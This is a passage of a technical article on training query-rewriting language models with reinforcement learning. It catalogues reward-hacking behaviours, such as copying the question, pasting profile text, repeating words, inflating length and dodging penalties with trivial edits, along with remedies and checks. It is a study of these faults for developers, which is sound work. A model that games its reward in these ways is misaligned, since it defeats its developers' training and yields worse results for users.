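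The penalty is 0.05 in the text of *SAGE* but 0.02 in its results table. The paper calls an explicit penalty necessary, yet the new prompt accounts for the whole improvement. No run combined the old prompt with the penalty, so we don't know what the penalty would do without the new prompt.

The paper suggests that the score fell slightly because the penalty forced changes to questions that were already best. This is plausible, but a difference of 0.002 could easily be chance. In another experiment, the developers subtracted the batch's median from every reward. This should have no effect because GRPO already subtracts the group's average, but the score was 0.0024 higher on HotpotQA and 0.026 higher on NFCorpus, a medical collection.

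The penalty's drawback is easier to see in a single group. Suppose three of four outputs copy the question and score 0.88, while the fourth is a rewrite that scores 0.85. Without a penalty, GRPO makes the rewrite less likely. With a penalty of 0.05, the copies drop to 0.83 and GRPO makes the rewrite more likely, even though it retrieves worse results. If all four outputs are copies, they all lose 0.05 and the penalty has no effect. The penalty therefore has to start before the model produces only copies.

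Rewarding only the improvement over the original question doesn't discourage copying under GRPO either. *TongSearch-QR* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) rewards a rewrite for how much closer its embedding is to the relevant documents than the question's embedding is, so a copy of the question gets zero. But subtracting the question's score from every reward in the group leaves the advantages unchanged, so a copy still gets the highest advantage if the other rewrites are worse.

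Qin and colleagues also call their reward immune to hacking because it doesn't score intermediate steps. That claim seems too strong, since *GRAPE* used raw similarity as its reward, and Recall@1 fell as similarity rose.

### One changed word

A model can easily escape a penalty for identical text. If the code compares the raw strings, changing a comma to a colon would be enough. With BM25, adding "the" to the question would avoid the penalty and retrieve the same documents. *SAGE* doesn't report how much the changed queries differed from the questions, so the 99.8% may include near-copies.

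*SAM-D2Q* (2026) uses a stricter rule. It trains a model to write queries that a shop attaches to its products, so that customers' searches can match those products. A query gets no reward if it adds no useful new terms or isn't relevant enough to the product.

For ordinary search, requiring new words would rule out some good rewrites. One example in *SAGE*'s prompt shortens a chatty question to "Eiffel Tower location in Paris", which contains no new words. The policy could also satisfy the rule by adding an irrelevant word, unless a separate check caught it. A compromise is to compare the stemmed content words of the query and the question, and treat the query as a copy only if the two sets match. A query that swaps one word for a synonym would still not count as a copy.

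### Whether copying is a fault

If the original question is already the best query, copying it is the right decision. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* tested an 8-billion-parameter model that rewrote queries for dense retrievers without reinforcement learning. On average, rewriting lowered nDCG@10 by 9.0% on FiQA (financial questions), raised it by 5.1% on TREC-COVID (queries about the pandemic), and made no clear difference on SciFact (scientific claims).

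One FiQA question was "Is it possible to transfer stock into my Roth IRA?" The relevant document contains "transfer" but not "rollover". The rewrite replaced "transfer" with "rollover", and the score fell from 1 to 0. On TREC-COVID, replacing "2019-nCOV" with the more common "COVID-19" raised a query's score from 0.32 to 0.87.

The study also estimated how much a system could gain by choosing between the original query and the rewrite each time. With one of the retrievers, always choosing the better one would raise the score from 0.500 to 0.530 on FiQA and from 0.513 to 0.594 on TREC-COVID. A simple classifier for predicting harmful rewrites did only a little better than chance, and using it did not significantly improve on never rewriting.

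Copying is therefore a problem only when the policy could have found a better query. To test this, a developer can take 200 questions that the policy copied, sample 16 rewrites of each from the starting model, and choose the best one for each question with one retrieval measure or set of labels. If the chosen rewrites also beat the originals on a separate set of labels, the policy has stopped exploring too early. Using the same labels to choose and judge the rewrites would exaggerate the gain, because the best of 16 rewrites scores well partly by luck.

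A penalty on copying could also apply only early in training, to encourage exploration, and then fall to zero so that the policy can copy when copying is best. The copying might return once the penalty is gone. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds penalties during training as new exploits appear. It introduced a penalty for excessive length in creative writing at step 25 and had to reintroduce it at step 45.

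### When the policy copies its source

A policy can also copy from other text in its input. At LinkedIn, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to read a member's profile and write a short job-search query. A good query names the role and perhaps the seniority or field, but leaves out employers, dates and other personal details. An 8-billion-parameter model used a rubric to score each query from −1 to +1. The reward involved no retriever, so the results apply to retrieval rewards only by analogy.

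The early rubric didn't penalise copying from the profile, and the policy learned to paste long stretches of it into its queries. Liu and colleagues then wrote a better rubric and added a rule that any query containing a six-word sequence or a date range copied from the profile received a reward of −1 without going to the judge. A larger model from another family graded the final results using a stricter rubric.

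| Training run | Independent judge's score | Mean query length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.595 | 14.1 |
| GRPO, early rubric | −0.646 | 105.9 |
| GRPO, better rubric | 0.559 | 17.1 |
| GRPO, better rubric and copying rule | 0.706 | 17.2 |
| RLOO, better rubric | 0.688 | 17.2 |
| REINFORCE++, better rubric | 0.702 | 16.7 |
| PPO, better rubric | 0.612 | 18.3 |

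The better rubric stopped the long copying, and the rule then raised GRPO's score by 0.147. It isn't clear how, since few queries could have broken the six-word limit. Six words usually take more than 30 characters, and queries already averaged 17 characters without the rule. Perhaps most of the violations were date ranges, or happened early in training. The paper doesn't report how often the rule applied. Its 0.03 margin of error accounts for the choice of test profiles but not for variation between training runs, so some of the gain may be chance.

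The total gain from GRPO with the rule was 0.265 under the training judge and 0.111 under the independent judge, which is the factor of 2.4 mentioned earlier. Part of this gap may come from the independent judge's stricter rubric.

RLOO and REINFORCE++ did about as well without the rule as GRPO did with it. RLOO compares each output's reward with the average of the others in its group, and REINFORCE++ compares it with the average of the whole batch. All four algorithms had the same KL coefficient, 0.001, so the strength of the KL penalty can't explain the differences.

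Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO is more sensitive to false high scores because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three queries in a group of four score 0 and a copied one wrongly scores 0.5. The copied query's advantage is 1.73 under GRPO and 0.5 under RLOO. If it scores 1 instead, its advantage stays at 1.73 under GRPO but rises to 1 under RLOO. GRPO therefore magnifies small leads the most, whether they are false or genuine. The suggested explanation remains a hypothesis because the LinkedIn study includes no run of GRPO without the division or of RLOO with it.

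A model could get around the rule by copying five words at a time or changing every sixth word. The rule can also penalize a good query. "Senior vice president of human resources" is a reasonable job search, but it has six words and would earn −1 if the profile contained the same title.

### Repeated words

Wang, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *Deep Reinforced Query Reformulation for Information Retrieval*, dealt with repetition in an older kind of model, a small neural network with no pre-trained word representations. They trained it on pairs of queries that shared a relevant document. Half the reward measured word overlap with the other query in the pair, and the rest was a prediction of how well the rewrite would retrieve documents, based on statistics about its words rather than an actual search.

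In early experiments, the model tended to repeat words, so the researchers replaced each repeat with a padding token before measuring the overlap. Each repeat then counted as a wrong word.

The queries were still strange. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", the model wrote "what is the palsy of before something", and 35 of its 43 test rewrites began with "what is". A similar model trained without reinforcement learning began 28 of 43 rewrites the same way, so reinforcement learning wasn't the only cause. Wang and colleagues suspect that the lack of pre-trained word representations caused the problem.

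The system combined each rewrite with the original query, which probably brought the repetition back. Once the index drops common words, the rewrite about palsy adds little to the query except a second "palsy". Wang and colleagues list this rewrite among those that improved results, perhaps because the extra weight on that word helped. Across all test queries, however, nDCG@10 rose only from 0.546 to 0.547 with their basic ranking method, which is not a significant gain.

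Later systems penalise repeated phrases. In *Gazal-R1* (2025), a medical reasoning model learned to repeat phrases after its developers began rewarding length, so they added a penalty based on the share of repeated three-word sequences. *HAPO* (2025) subtracts a similar measure from a mathematics model's reward. The model's answers became shorter, but accuracy fell by about a further 5%, 8% and 9% on three benchmarks. The paper suggests that the penalty was too strong.

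ActiveQA's Gandhi rewrite repeats single words but no phrases, so neither penalty would catch it. A rule for queries should count repeated content words instead. The policy could still learn to avoid this penalty by using synonyms or invented word forms, like ActiveQA's "densey".

It may be simpler to delete duplicate words before the query reaches the retriever, both in training and in use. Repeating a word then can't raise the reward, so the reward needs no extra term to discourage it. However, a BM25 policy can no longer give a word more weight by repeating it, though the developer could let it write explicit weights instead.

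Verma recommends a repetition penalty, a length limit and a KL coefficient of at least 0.005 to reduce repetition in general. The first two are reasonable starting points, but the right KL coefficient depends on the scale of the reward.

### Growing length

Before penalising length, a developer should check how the training code averages its updates. Verma traces one kind of length growth to averaging over all the tokens in a batch, which gives long correct outputs more influence than short ones. The outputs keep getting longer while accuracy stays flat. Averaging within each output first, so that every output counts equally, removes this pressure without changing the reward.

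If the reward needs a length term, multiplying by it is safer than subtracting it. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that subtracting a length penalty lowered the task reward at every strength tested, while a multiplied version kept improving. This is probably because subtraction can favour a useless short output. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per word. A 3-word query that finds nothing scores −0.03, higher than the −0.05 for a 40-word query with an nDCG of 0.35. Multiplying by 25/40 instead would give the long query 0.22 and leave the useless one at zero. *CoRe* also multiplies its length-and-stop penalty.

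Developers sometimes combine many such rules. *EAGER* (2026), which trains a model to suggest shopping queries, uses a weighted sum of eight rule-based rewards. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every added component gives the policy something new to exploit. In a weighted sum, high scores on other rules can also offset the penalty for breaking one. LinkedIn's fixed −1 prevents this, but it penalizes wrongly flagged queries more heavily.

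### Asking for a passage instead of a rewrite

Another approach is to change what the model writes. In OPQE (On-policy Pseudo-document Query Expansion), Xu and colleagues trained a policy to write a short pseudo-document, a passage that might answer the question, and add it to the original question. The retriever searches with the combined text, and the reward still comes from the results.

The table compares the passage policy with the direct rewriting policy discussed earlier, which replaces the question. Both have 7 billion parameters. The last column shows scores for passages that GPT-4o mini wrote without further training. Question answering uses Hit@20 and document search uses nDCG@10.

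| Task | Retriever | Original question | Direct rewriting | Question plus trained passage | Question plus GPT-4o mini passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | BM25 | 70.2 | 75.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 |
| Question answering | E5-base-v2 (dense) | 79.9 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 79.7 |
| Document search | BM25 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Document search | Contriever-msmarco (dense) | 56.0 | 57.5 | 58.1 | 56.6 |

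The trained passages did better than direct rewriting in three of the four rows and equally well in the other. The biggest gain was 2.6 points, for document search with BM25. With BM25, a stronger untrained model did as well or better, so a developer should try prompting one before training a model with reinforcement learning.

Some individual scores fell, which the averages don't show. With the dense retriever, trained passages lowered the score on MS MARCO's ordinary test queries from 40.7 to 37.5, but raised it from 66.6 to 70.5 on a 2020 competition that used the same documents. The competition has much fuller relevance labels, so some of the apparent loss on the ordinary queries may come from relevant documents that nobody had labelled.

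It's unclear which part of the change helped. The outputs were longer, and Xu and colleagues did not separate the effect of length. The prompts also differed. For Natural Questions with BM25, the direct rewriting prompt asked for Boolean operators, while the passage prompt asked for ordinary prose. With the dense retriever, the direct rewriting prompt already told the model to keep the original question and add to it, which may be why the two methods scored so similarly.

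### Why keeping the question limits the damage

When BM25 simply counts query words, the score for a combined query is the sum of the scores for its parts. A bad passage can't take away the points that a document earns from the question, but it can give more points to a wrong document. These scores are invented:

| Query | Relevant document | Wrong document |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 10 | 4 |
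| Passage alone | 2 | 14 |
| Question once, plus passage | 12 | 18 |
| Question five times, plus passage | 52 | 34 |

With one copy of the question in the query, the passage still pushes the wrong document to the top, but five copies restore the right order. *Retrieval-Feedback-Driven Distillation and Preference Alignment for Efficient LLM-based Query Expansion* (2026) repeats the question five times for this reason. A developer who does the same should measure repetition only in the text the model wrote. Repeating the question also reduces the influence of a good passage, which is a drawback when the question itself retrieves poorly.

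*Query Expansion Should Be Coordinated* (2026) keeps one copy of the question and multiplies each document's BM25 score for the question by its score for the combined query. In the example, the relevant document gets 10 × 12 = 120 and the wrong one gets 4 × 18 = 72. This is a stronger safeguard, but a document that shares no words with the question scores zero, and finding such documents is often the reason for adding a passage.

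A dense retriever offers less protection because it embeds the question and the passage as one text. If it averaged the token vectors, a 10-token question followed by a 100-token passage would contribute only about 9% of the result. The developer could instead embed the two separately and combine their vectors with fixed weights.

The prompt also does not guarantee that the question stays intact. In Xu and colleagues' setup, the model writes out the question before the passage, so it could shorten or change the question if that raised the reward. It is safer to have the model write only the passage and let the code add the question.

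Adding the question also makes some of the checks described earlier miss faults. The full question followed by "howard howard howard" would pass the reader test and keep all the question's important words, so these checks need to run on the passage alone. Since the prompt asks for a passage that answers the question, the passage will often contain a guessed answer, so the earlier test with wrong answers is worth running here as well.

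A model trained with one retriever can write passages that also work well with others. Qin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write up to 500 tokens of reasoning about a question, with a reward based on one dense retriever's embeddings. On BRIGHT, searching with this text raised nDCG@10 from 14.5 to 27.9 for BM25 and from 24.4 to 31.9 for ReasonIR, another dense retriever. The comparison doesn't include the same model before training, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

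### Symptoms and first remedies

The remedies below are starting points, and most have not been tested against a retrieval reward. After applying one, the developer should run the check and confirm that the results hold on a measure that training didn't use.

| Symptom | First remedy | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The query copies the question | Use a prompt that encourages rewriting, and add a penalty only if copying continues | See whether sampled rewrites beat the original on separate labels |
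| The query pastes in source text | Give a fixed low reward for long copied sequences | Look for shorter or lightly edited copies, and for good queries that the rule rejects |
| The query repeats words | Delete duplicates before searching | Look for synonyms and odd word forms in their place |
| Queries grow but results don't improve | Fix the averaging of updates, then multiply the reward by a mild length factor | Track the share of outputs that hit the limit |
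| The query lists several intents | Correct the relevance model or labels that favour such lists | Delete all but one intent and score the query again |
| A guessed answer replaces the question | Have the code add the original question | Replace the guess with a wrong answer of the same type |
| The query drops part of the question | Have the code add the original question | Run the reader test on the model's own text |
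| The query contains Boolean operators that the engine ignores | Stop asking for operators in the prompt | Inspect the parsed query and compare scores without the operators |
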